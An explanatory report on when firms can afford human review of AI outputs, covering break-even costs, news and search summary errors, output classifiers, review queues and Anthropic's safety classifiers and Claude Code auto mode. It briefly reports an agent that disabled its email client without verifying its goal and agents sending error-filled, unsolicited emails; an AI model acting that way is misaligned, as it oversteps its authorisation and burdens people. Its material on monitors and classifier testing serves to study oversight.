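Even when review is worth its cost to the firm, a worker may have little reason to do it. Fahn and Li argue that a polished document used to be some evidence of careful work, but that because of AI it no longer is. Managers still reward the documents people produce, while checking takes time and produces little that managers can see. They cite Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that don't exist. Looking up a paper takes only a minute or two, so the time needed for checking is unlikely to fully explain why these errors were missed.

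The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of the incentive a worker would need to check replies. Suppose the invented firm pays by the reply, so that a one-minute check costs the worker 50 cents in lost earnings. The worker gains from checking only if a bad reply costs them more than $71, or over two hours' pay. At a 0.1% error rate, the penalty would have to exceed $714, or about three days' pay.

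Firms can't usually fine their workers like that, and bonuses are an expensive substitute. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that can see whether the result is good but not how carefully someone worked. To make careful work worthwhile, the firm must pay for each good result at least:

(effort cost of careful work − effort cost of careless work) ÷ chance that careless work fails

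Citing earlier experiments, Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. This widens the difference in effort, so the required payment grows. A more reliable AI also raises the payment, because careless work fails less often. If unchecked replies fail 1% of the time and a perfect check costs the worker 50 cents of effort, the formula requires a payment of $50 for every good reply. In the model, a firm facing such costs may give up on careful work and offer narrower, lower-paid jobs, even when this leaves both the firm and its workers worse off.

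Huang and colleagues find that workers can stop checking suddenly. Each worker in their model compares the personal benefit of checking with the effort, so a small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can reverse the decision. As the AI improves, people who are poor at spotting its errors may hand over work they used to do themselves and accept the results unchecked. To show how real data would fit the model, they use one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on 17 cases. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time and matched them on 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

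A more practical solution is to reward the checking itself. In Huang and colleagues' model, more workers check when the firm pays for verification it can observe. The invented firm could do this by planting errors and basing a bonus on the share each reviewer catches, instead of waiting for rare real failures. Fahn and Li would also make catching a subtle error a path to promotion.

### What the average hides

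The rule uses the average loss per error, which can be misleading when a few errors cause most of the damage. Zellinger and Thomson estimate this average for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume that a claim costs $500,000, that doctors face one for every 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of claims involve a real error, and that 1% of diagnoses are wrong. On these figures, one error in 1,500 leads to a claim, and the average error costs $333. In the same passage, they also give an estimate of about $1,000. Review of the summary in the table breaks even at $357 per error, so it would pay for itself only at the higher estimate. Both estimates leave out harm to patients who never sue.

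A firm that relies on its own records may miss the largest losses. Suppose most of the invented firm's errors cost $30, but one in 100,000 costs $10 million, perhaps because a reply gives dangerous safety advice. The true average is $130, so review pays for itself. With 10,000 errors a month, however, a $10 million error occurs only about once every ten months. More than half of all six-month periods would contain no such error, and a firm looking at one of those would see an average of $30 and wrongly drop review. The average also doesn't show whether the firm could survive losing $10 million. Review would reduce that risk, but reviewers would still miss 30% of these errors.

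The rule also treats each error as a separate event. Papadakis, who applied Deming's rule to manufacturing examples, points out that it assumes continuous monitoring and no batches from a process that has gone out of control. AI systems can easily break that assumption. If someone enters the wrong return period in a help article, the model may repeat it to 2,000 customers.

In such a batch, the first few checks are worth far more than the rule implies. If each reviewer has an independent 70% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that five reviewers all miss it is about 0.2%. Once one of them reports it, the firm can correct the article and search for the other affected replies, so reading the rest individually adds little. But if the reviewers learned the policy from the same article, they may approve all 2,000 replies.

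For suppliers with almost perfect records, Baudin recommends treating a single defect as a sign that something has changed and inspecting every part until the problem is solved. The invented firm makes too many errors to do this after each one, but it could start checking every output when the same mistake appears twice in a day.

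## Which deployments lose per-output review

The break-even rule requires an estimate of what an error costs, and a firm planning a new deployment rarely has a good one. It can answer five simpler questions much sooner:

1. How many different outputs would each available reviewer have to read?
2. How quickly does the recipient need the output?
3. Does checking it take as long as doing the work without AI?
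4. Can the recipient notice an error?
5. Can the firm undo the effect?

### What each answer changes

Sending the same output to more people doesn't add to the review work. A marketing email that goes to a million customers needs one careful reading, whereas a million different support replies need a million. The number of people who can do the checking also matters. If 10,000 employees each send 30 AI-drafted emails a day, the company produces 300,000 drafts, but each sender has only 30 to read, which takes ten minutes at 20 seconds a draft.

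In the break-even rule, urgency raises the cost of delay, and slow checking raises the cost of review. If checking takes as long as doing the work, a firm that reviews every output saves no time by using AI, so it has little reason to keep both the AI and the review.

The loss from an error depends on whether the recipient notices it and whether the firm can reverse it. A customer who sees that a chatbot has the wrong delivery address can correct it in seconds. An error that nobody notices or reverses usually does more damage, so the case for review is stronger. But some deployments lose review even though their errors are hard to notice and reverse, because volume, speed or checking time makes it impractical.

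The table applies the questions to some common deployments. The entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Deployment | Outputs per reviewer | Needed within | Checking as slow as doing? | Can the recipient notice an error? | Can the firm undo it? | Review of each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft that a person sends | Dozens a day | Hours | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually stays |
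| Email sent unattended | No fixed limit | Minutes to hours | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Goes |
| News or search summary | Millions a day | Seconds | Often | Rarely, and almost never an omission | Rarely | Goes |
| Support chat: answer | Thousands a day | Seconds | Nearly | Sometimes | Often, until the customer acts on it | Goes |
| Support chat: refund or other action | Far fewer | Hours to days | No | Usually, but may not report a gain | Sometimes | Often stays |
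| Court filing | A few a week | Days to weeks | No | Yes, and opponents look for errors | Rarely | Stays |

### Email

When a person sends an AI-drafted email, review takes little extra time because the sender has to open the draft anyway. The sender usually knows the recipient and the purpose, so they can check a routine email in seconds. But the check isn't necessarily reliable. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients missed most of the serious errors, and an office worker with 30 drafts to approve may well skim them too.

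When software sends email itself, nobody has to read it first. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. In two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to non-governmental organisations and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, invented details or similar faults. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. One person could have read all 300 emails in five hours, at a minute each, so volume did not rule out review. A firm can likewise choose to give up review, for example because it wants a sales agent that works overnight.

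Email that agents send unattended also takes up the recipient's time, even if it contains no errors. On 25 December 2025, the same project told its agents to perform random acts of kindness, and one of them emailed the programmer Rob Pike, who replied angrily. According to Gizmodo, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents behave. A reviewer looking only for factual mistakes might have approved the email to Pike.

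Recipients sometimes recognise an automated message by its timing rather than its content. In *My bot pen pal* (Jones, 2026), the writer of a *Nature* newsletter about AI describes getting unusually long and thoughtful replies from someone called Hector. The replies aroused suspicion because they arrived seconds after the newsletter went out.

Other recipients are easier to fool. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, received loaded questions from a supposed reporter who offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to the head of another nonprofit, whose AI detection tool helped show that the reporter did not exist. The fake reporter's site had published nearly 100 articles with real quotes gathered by fake writers, so other people had evidently answered.

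### Summaries

To check a summary, a reviewer has to read its source. A false statement can be quick to find, because the reviewer can search the source for the relevant passage. With an omission, the reviewer has nothing to search for and has to read the whole source, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save. Even with the source beside them, clinicians in the study cited earlier found only about half of the omissions.

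Someone who reads only the summary has almost no chance of spotting an omission. For example, a summary of a medicine leaflet can leave out the warning about alcohol and still contain only true sentences.

Nobody at Apple or the news organisations saw Apple's news summaries before readers did, because a model on the iPhone itself condensed the notifications from news apps. In December 2024, some readers saw a summary under the BBC's logo with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists other errors, including a summary that named the winner of the world darts championship hours before the competition began.

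The BBC complained that month, but according to its *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025), Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer. After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month. Like customer complaints, these incidents don't give an error rate. The false headlines were sensational and easy to disprove, but a wrong summary of a minor council vote could have passed unnoticed.

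Apple restored notification summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and later released them to everyone. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple said it had improved the summaries, put them in italics with a label, and let users choose whether to receive them. Apple also made readers responsible for checking the summaries. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes Apple's warning, which appeared in red text: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

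Some faults show up only when many outputs are compared. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 200 generated news stories, varying the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity in 53% of cases for White characters, 64% for Black characters, and over 80% for Hispanic or Asian characters. Each summary could be accurate on its own, so a person checking them one at a time would find nothing to correct. In another test, the model invented an association in 15% of 900 social scenarios, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size. These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the model probably errs less often on ordinary notifications.

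Journalists have also measured how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers chose questions that audiences commonly ask, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and did not try to trick the assistants. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

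The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of answers having a significant fault such as citing a page that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers and missing context affected 14%, and some answers had more than one kind of problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants.

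The 20% is the closest of these figures to a rate of serious errors, since the 45% also includes correct answers with bad links. The judges worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants used, so they may have been stricter about sources. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they almost never warned a reader by refusing.

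Checking on this scale took a lot of labour. Each journalist rated only about 11 answers, including some to local questions, but the results did not appear until October. By then, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. In the most recent test, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians specified what each answer should include and avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. A language model graded them against the physicians' criteria, and they earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

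Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for 11%, so the score doesn't mean that nearly half of the answers were false. On the questions with a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed. More worryingly, in 2,065 cases physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews in those cases made at least one such claim. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, and its criteria suit longer answers, so the completeness score may understate how complete Google's ordinary results are.

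Short factual questions produce much better scores. The *New York Times* asked the AI company Oumi to test 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, another OpenAI test set. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It also objected to using one AI to grade another, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Agnoli's team also used AI graders, but checked them against human judgements.

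In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the overviews for searches that were trending on Google in March and April 2026. They divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages Google cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one source and 7.0% did not appear in the sources. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 11.0% is not an error rate. The average overview made about 13 claims and the typical one cited eight sources, so checking an overview properly would often take longer than finding the answer by ordinary search.

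Google could not hire enough people to do this checking. It handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The Star. Xu and colleagues saw an overview on 13.7% of their searches, and Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found one on 18%. If those shares hold for all searches, Google displays roughly 80 to 100 million overviews an hour. Checking each one for a minute would take 1.3 to 1.7 million reviewers working at any given moment. Google can't save much by checking popular answers once and reusing them, because its system may write a new answer each time someone repeats a search.

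### Support chat

A customer in a live chat expects an answer within seconds. Checking each reply for one minute would add five minutes of waiting to a conversation with five replies, even if a reviewer were always free.

Keeping enough reviewers free to check each reply immediately would be expensive. The invented firm's million replies a month come to about 23 a minute, so with one-minute checks it would need at least 24 reviewers on duty day and night. If the busiest hour brings three times as many replies, it would need about 70, many of whom would have little to do at quieter times. The illustrative cost of $500,000 a month assumes that reviewers are never idle. That assumption is realistic for email, which can wait in a queue, but it makes the estimate too low for live chat.

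To check an AI's reply to a customer, a reviewer has to read the customer's question, the earlier messages and the relevant policy. That is most of the work of answering, so checking every reply saves little work compared with having a person handle the chat. Companies such as Klarna and Meta let an AI assistant answer customers directly. Volume and speed have put similar pressure on social media moderation, where people no longer review most AI decisions individually.

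Support chatbots can also take actions, such as issuing refunds, which are easier to review than answers. If a chatbot promises a refund by mistake, the shop can often correct this before paying, but if the chatbot pays the refund itself, the shop has to ask for the money back.

A firm can hold an action for approval without stopping the conversation. The chatbot can tell the customer that it has passed on her request, and a worker can decide an hour later. There are usually far fewer actions than answers. If 2% of the invented firm's replies involve a refund, checking those 20,000 refunds for a minute each would cost $10,000 a month, compared with $500,000 for checking every reply.

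The person approving or checking an action shouldn't rely on the AI's account of it. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes an agent that was trying to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting emails. The agent disabled its email client instead, without properly verifying that the information was gone. Someone checking its work would have to look in the mailbox itself.

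### Where review persists

Lawyers who use AI to draft documents still have to review what they file in court. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing and, by signing, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and legal arguments.

For legal filings, most of the five answers differ from those for support chat. A lawyer might file a few documents a week and usually has days or weeks to prepare them. Checking a filing takes much less time than researching and writing it, and looking up a cited case may take only a minute or two. The consequences of an error are also harder to undo, because a client can lose an argument or a whole case.

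A support customer who notices a mistake can often prevent a loss. In court, a mistake harms the sender once someone notices it, because the opposing lawyer will try to exploit it and the judge may impose a penalty. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $200 an hour spends an hour looking up every citation in a filing. If 5% of filings contain an invented case and the search catches 95% of them, the search breaks even when each such filing would otherwise lead to a loss of about $4,200. It would pay for itself if each one led to a fine like the one in New York, even without counting the harm to the client or the lawyer's reputation.

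Even legal work can go unreviewed when volume grows. In the "robo-signing" scandal of 2010, employees of US mortgage companies signed thousands of foreclosure documents without reading them. A firm should therefore ask the five questions about its own workload rather than about the type of document.

### The recipient as reviewer

Firms that drop review often ask the recipient to check the output instead. Google uses the fine print under its overviews to tell people to double-check the answers, much as Apple does in its warning. This can work because recipients are reading the output anyway and sometimes know more than any reviewer could. A customer knows what she ordered, and a programmer who runs code soon finds out whether it works.

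Review by users can also work when contrary evidence is visible. The Star describes a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of it. Directly below was a newspaper headline about Hogan's death. But a user who sees a contradiction may not be able to tell which answer is right. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, a highlighted answer from a web page, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

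Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary. People can check an answer without clicking its sources, so the 1% doesn't measure all checking. But if the invented firm's customers checked only 1% of replies and caught every error in them, they would stop about 100 serious errors a month, while paid reviewers would stop 7,000.

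Recipients also have less reason to check outputs they trust. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

Even people who check the sources may not find the answer. When Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave the wrong year and linked to three pages. One didn't mention the opening, one was inexact, and the third gave two different years. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them, so the presence of links indicated little about quality. On the riskiest questions, 17.6% of overviews had no sources, compared with 6.4% on the least risky, although the difference was smaller for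 short questions.

AI errors sometimes harm someone other than the recipient. The false headline about Mangione misinformed the readers who saw it, but it also put the BBC's reputation at risk, and the BBC had no chance to check the summary first. In the research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Asking customers to check also shifts the work of review to them rather than removing it. If every customer of the invented firm spent a minute verifying each reply, they would spend the same 16,700 hours a month as its reviewers, without pay. The firm may still be held responsible for errors, too. Bonk reported in June 2026 that a German court had held Google liable for false answers in its overviews (*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

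A firm that still relies on its customers to check replies can show them the evidence, as it would for its own reviewers. If a reply includes the date the headphones arrived, 3 May, and the shop's 14-day limit on returns, the customer can check the date against her own records and work out the deadline.

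## Checking outputs before they are sent

Customers catch too few errors to replace paid reviewers, but software can check every reply before it is sent and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. At the accuracy assumed below, the invented firm's reviewers would have about 97% less to read, and the firm would still correct 80% as many errors as if they read every reply. Whether real software is that accurate depends mostly on the kind of error it has to find.

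### How an output classifier works

An output classifier learns from examples labelled as good or bad to give bad replies high scores and good ones low scores. It can then score new replies, usually between 0 and 1. Some firms skip this training and instruct a general-purpose language model to score the replies instead.

The firm then chooses a threshold and holds back any reply that scores above it. Suppose the reply that wrongly promises a refund on headphones within 30 days scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it, but 0.9 would let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also stops more good replies, so a supplier's catch rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

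Serious errors are rare, so a firm may have too few real ones to train a classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to generate examples. The company wrote rules about which content to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then produced many examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, in different languages and styles. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

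*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a checker for invented content in support replies that relies partly on human labels. When an early version flags a reply, a person verifies the flag, and any false alarm becomes a training example of a good reply that looks bad. When it passes a reply, stronger language models check the verdict, and the developers discard any reply on which the models disagree. This saves labour, but a reply containing an error that all the models miss enters the training data labelled as good.

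The firm can block a flagged reply, have the model rewrite it, or escalate it to a person. Blocking leaves the customer without an answer. Rewriting costs very little, and *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies a version in which the model makes doubtful details vaguer. The reply about the headphones might then say only that the shop accepts returns for a limited time, which is true but doesn't answer the customer's question. If the same classifier checks the rewritten reply, it will again miss any error it can't recognise. Escalation adds a person's judgement and costs 50 cents a reply.

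### Forbidden content and unsupported facts

A classifier can usually recognise a threat or an insult from the text alone, but to find a false statement it has to compare the text with a source. If a reply tells a customer they have 30 days to return an item, for example, the classifier needs the returns policy to check that.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that detect forbidden content. The five that caught the most harmful model responses caught 94% to 96% of them. Four of the five wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of harmless responses, and the other flagged 6.9%. Each check took 0.13 to 1.12 seconds, and 1,000 checks cost 1.4 to 95 cents, so checking the invented firm's million replies would cost $14 to $950.

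These results come from clear-cut, machine-written examples, and ordinary traffic is messier. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports F1 scores on six public test sets. F1 combines precision and catch rate, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard averaged 80.9 but ranged from 63.8 to 93.8. A firm can't assume that a classifier will perform as well on the firm's replies as it did in a published test.

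Test examples can also favour a classifier from the same family as the model that wrote them. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small model from the company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of its rivals, but a Mistral model had also written some of the requests. After an unrelated model rephrased those, the score fell to 94%.

Checks for factual support do worse. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested them on 29,320 claims, each paired with a source document. Two commercial models each caught about 66% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 11% to 12% of supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells a system that combines those two models with a third. That system caught 77% of unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 18% of supported ones, and it performed about as well overall as the best published checker.

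Catch rates were lowest for summaries of full-length news articles, where a single wrong detail often appears among several correct sentences. One of the commercial models caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The combined system, which checks each part of a summary separately, caught 33.

In some tests, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on whether cited web pages supported the claims in a long report with planted errors. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest errors and nearly all of the most obvious ones, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims the pages did support. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest and was not measurably better at judging factual support.

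*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports more encouraging results from comparing three AI judges with a human annotator. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that the annotator considered unsupported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed one. The three judges each wrongly rejected three to five of the 55 supported claims (5% to 9%). The sample was small, but the result suggests that good models can do much better than the two larger tests imply when the claims are easier to check.

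Evidence from customer service is thin. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a support agent's output check identified invented content with more than 95% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how many errors the check missed.

These tests also mostly score individual claims, whereas a firm has to release or stop a whole reply. If good replies each contain five claims and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims independently, it will flag about 23% of good replies. A reply can also match its source and still be wrong, because the help article is out of date or the reply leaves out an important condition.

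### What a classifier saves

Suppose the invented firm's classifier has an 80% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate. These numbers are illustrative, like the rest of the example:

10,000 bad replies × 80% = 8,000 flagged

990,000 good replies × 2% = 19,800 flagged

8,000 + 19,800 = 27,800 flagged replies, of which about 29% are bad

Reviewing only the flagged replies takes about 463 hours a month and costs about $13,900. If reviewers catch 70% of the 8,000 errors in those replies, they correct 5,600. Full review corrects 7,000, but takes about 16,700 hours and costs $500,000. Reviewing only the flagged replies therefore cuts the firm's cost per corrected error from $71 to about $2.50, plus a small amount for running the classifier.

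The firm could still have people read the 972,200 replies that the classifier passed. They would find another 1,400 errors at a cost of about $486,000, or $347 each. So reading them pays only if the average remaining error would cost the firm more than $347.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the errors the classifier finds as often as they catch other errors. If reviewers and the classifier tend to miss the same errors, reviewers will correct more than 5,600, up to all 7,000. If the classifier tends to find errors that reviewers overlook, reviewers could correct as few as 5,000. Their performance may also change, because errors now make up 29% of what they read instead of 1%. The research on rare targets suggests that this would help them, though they could also learn to dismiss flags too quickly because most are false alarms.

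A 2% false alarm rate is realistic for detecting forbidden content but optimistic for general fact-checking. With the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for their combined system, the firm's classifier would flag about 187,000 replies, and only 4% of them would be bad. Reviewing them would take about 3,100 hours and cost $93,000, or $17 for each of the roughly 5,400 errors corrected. That is still far cheaper than reading everything, but the reviewers would again be searching for rare errors.

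### Deciding how much to automate

Selective escalation means sending replies automatically when their scores suggest they are safe and escalating the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off with two quantities. Applied to the firm, they are:

coverage = replies sent without review ÷ all replies

selective risk = serious errors in replies sent without review ÷ replies sent without review

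If the invented firm sent everything automatically without a classifier, coverage would be 100% and selective risk would be 1%. The classifier above lowers coverage to 97.2% and selective risk to about 0.2%. Plotting coverage and selective risk at every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

The shape of the curve depends on how well the score separates good outputs from bad ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured this with small models answering multiple-choice questions. On science questions, one model could answer only 0.9% at a 10% error rate when the score was based on the probability it assigned to its own answers. It could answer 46.3% at the same error rate when the score came from asking it to verify its answers. On a test of common misconceptions, verification helped much less and a different score worked better, so a firm has to measure the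 curve on its own task.

The table shows what three thresholds might do for the invented firm. The strict and loose settings are also illustrative assumptions. The last column divides the increase in review cost from the row above by the increase in errors corrected.

| Setting | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Replies reviewed | Errors corrected | Cost of each extra correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
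| Flag only the worst | 60% | 0.5% | 10,950 | 4,200 | $1.30 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 27,800 | 5,600 | $6 |
| Flag anything doubtful | 95% | 20% | 207,500 | 6,650 | $86 |
| Review everything | – | – | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | $1,132 |

The firm should keep lowering the threshold until catching another error costs more than letting it through. If an error costs $60, the middle setting is the best of the four. If it costs $100, the firm should flag anything doubtful. The average cost per correction is a bad guide because the last 350 corrections in a full review cost more than ten times the $71 average. A firm that loses $100 per error would therefore lose money on them, even though the average is below $100.

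To find the real rates, the firm needs a random sample of replies that people have carefully labelled. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a simple procedure for choosing a threshold. For each possible threshold, the firm counts the errors among the replies it would have sent and calculates an upper limit on the error rate that allows for chance. It then chooses the threshold that lets it send the most replies while keeping this limit below its target.

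If the firm labelled 10,000 replies, it would expect about 20 errors among the 9,722 sent without review at the middle setting. It could then be 95% confident that the true selective risk is below 0.3%. With 1,000 labelled replies and two errors, it could be confident only that the risk is below about 0.65%. A firm that compares many thresholds on one sample may pick one that did well by luck, so it should confirm the choice on fresh replies. Hobbs and Hinson did this by fixing their rules before running the final test.

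Language models can help with the labelling but shouldn't do it alone. Leung and colleagues had six models label each claim, then had a person settle the disagreements. On the factual questions where the models disagreed, no model matched the person's verdict more than 67% of the time. The labels also go out of date. A threshold chosen for returns and refunds may not work when the firm launches a new product, changes a policy or switches to another model.

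### When the queue outgrows the staff

Reviewing the 27,800 flagged replies takes 463 hours a month, and three full-time reviewers can supply 480. Replies will still have to wait for review, because flags don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random during the reviewers' shifts and the length of each check varies around one minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about nine minutes. A fourth reviewer would cut the wait to about 25 seconds.

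If the number of flags rose by 10%, to 30,580 a month, the three reviewers could still check only 28,800 replies, and the backlog would grow by 1,780 every month. *SARC* (2026), a proposed control system for AI agents, therefore treats the rule for escalating cases and the number of staff as a single decision. A firm that lowers its escalation threshold without hiring more reviewers may only lengthen the queue.

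Without a rule for busy periods, reviewers will probably make their own. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the risk in each draft against the other work waiting. As the queue grows, the reviewer skips drafts they would check on a quiet day and spends the time on riskier ones. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but the firm may not notice that its reviewers are approving some flagged replies unread.

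*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. Once the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* is stricter and requires review time to stay within capacity at all times, so the share of cases admitted has to fall as volume grows. If the invented firm's flags doubled to 55,600, its three reviewers could check only about half of them.

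The firm then has to decide what to do with the others. It can raise the threshold and accept more errors, make customers wait, or replace the reply with a message saying that a person will answer later. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that delay becomes more expensive as a queue grows, for instance because customers leave. On that assumption, the firm would do better to raise the threshold early than to wait for a large backlog.

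### Production figures from Anthropic

The most detailed production figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its models from giving dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table combines the classifiers' 2025 results with those in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes their successor.

| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
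|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of requests |
| Misses in testing | 4.4% of 10,000 generated attacks succeeded | One high-risk weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |

The two figures for misses come from different tests, so they can't show how much the catch rate improved. In the first test, 86% of the attacks succeeded without a classifier. In the second, people spent an estimated 1,700 hours searching for weaknesses. Neither test measures how often the classifiers miss dangerous answers in ordinary use, where most people aren't trying to defeat them.

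Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attribute the savings to screening each exchange first with a probe, a check that takes very little compute and reads the calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 94.5% of exchanges and sent the other 5.5% to a classifier that takes more compute. Because the probe only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse them, Anthropic can set it to flag generously without annoying many users.

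The improvement in refusals is less clear than it looks in the table. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, their implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the successor's 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. The saving in computing power is much clearer, since the successor needed only 3.5% as much as the older design in the same comparison.

A support firm can't easily copy the probe, because the probe needs access to the model's internal calculations. The firm can copy the two-stage design, but may save less. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, two cheap models settled only 20% of factual claims. They were right 98.7% of the time, but an expensive third model had to read the other 80%. Hobbs and Hinson had tuned the system for accuracy, not cost. Even so, it makes sense that fact-checking needs the expensive stage more often than weapons screening does, because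 most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, while almost every support reply contains a fact to check.

A cautious threshold can have serious drawbacks, as Anthropic's later experience with Claude Fable 5 shows. The company launched the model with a classifier that caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

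Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted these false alarms because a single miss could be catastrophic. The company later rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but would have let more dangerous requests through.

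### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Users originally had to approve each potentially risky action, a form of per-output review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and introduces a mode in which a classifier screens these actions instead.

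Under fixed rules, the automatic mode first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo. Other actions go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's messages or the results of its actions, because including them made it less accurate.

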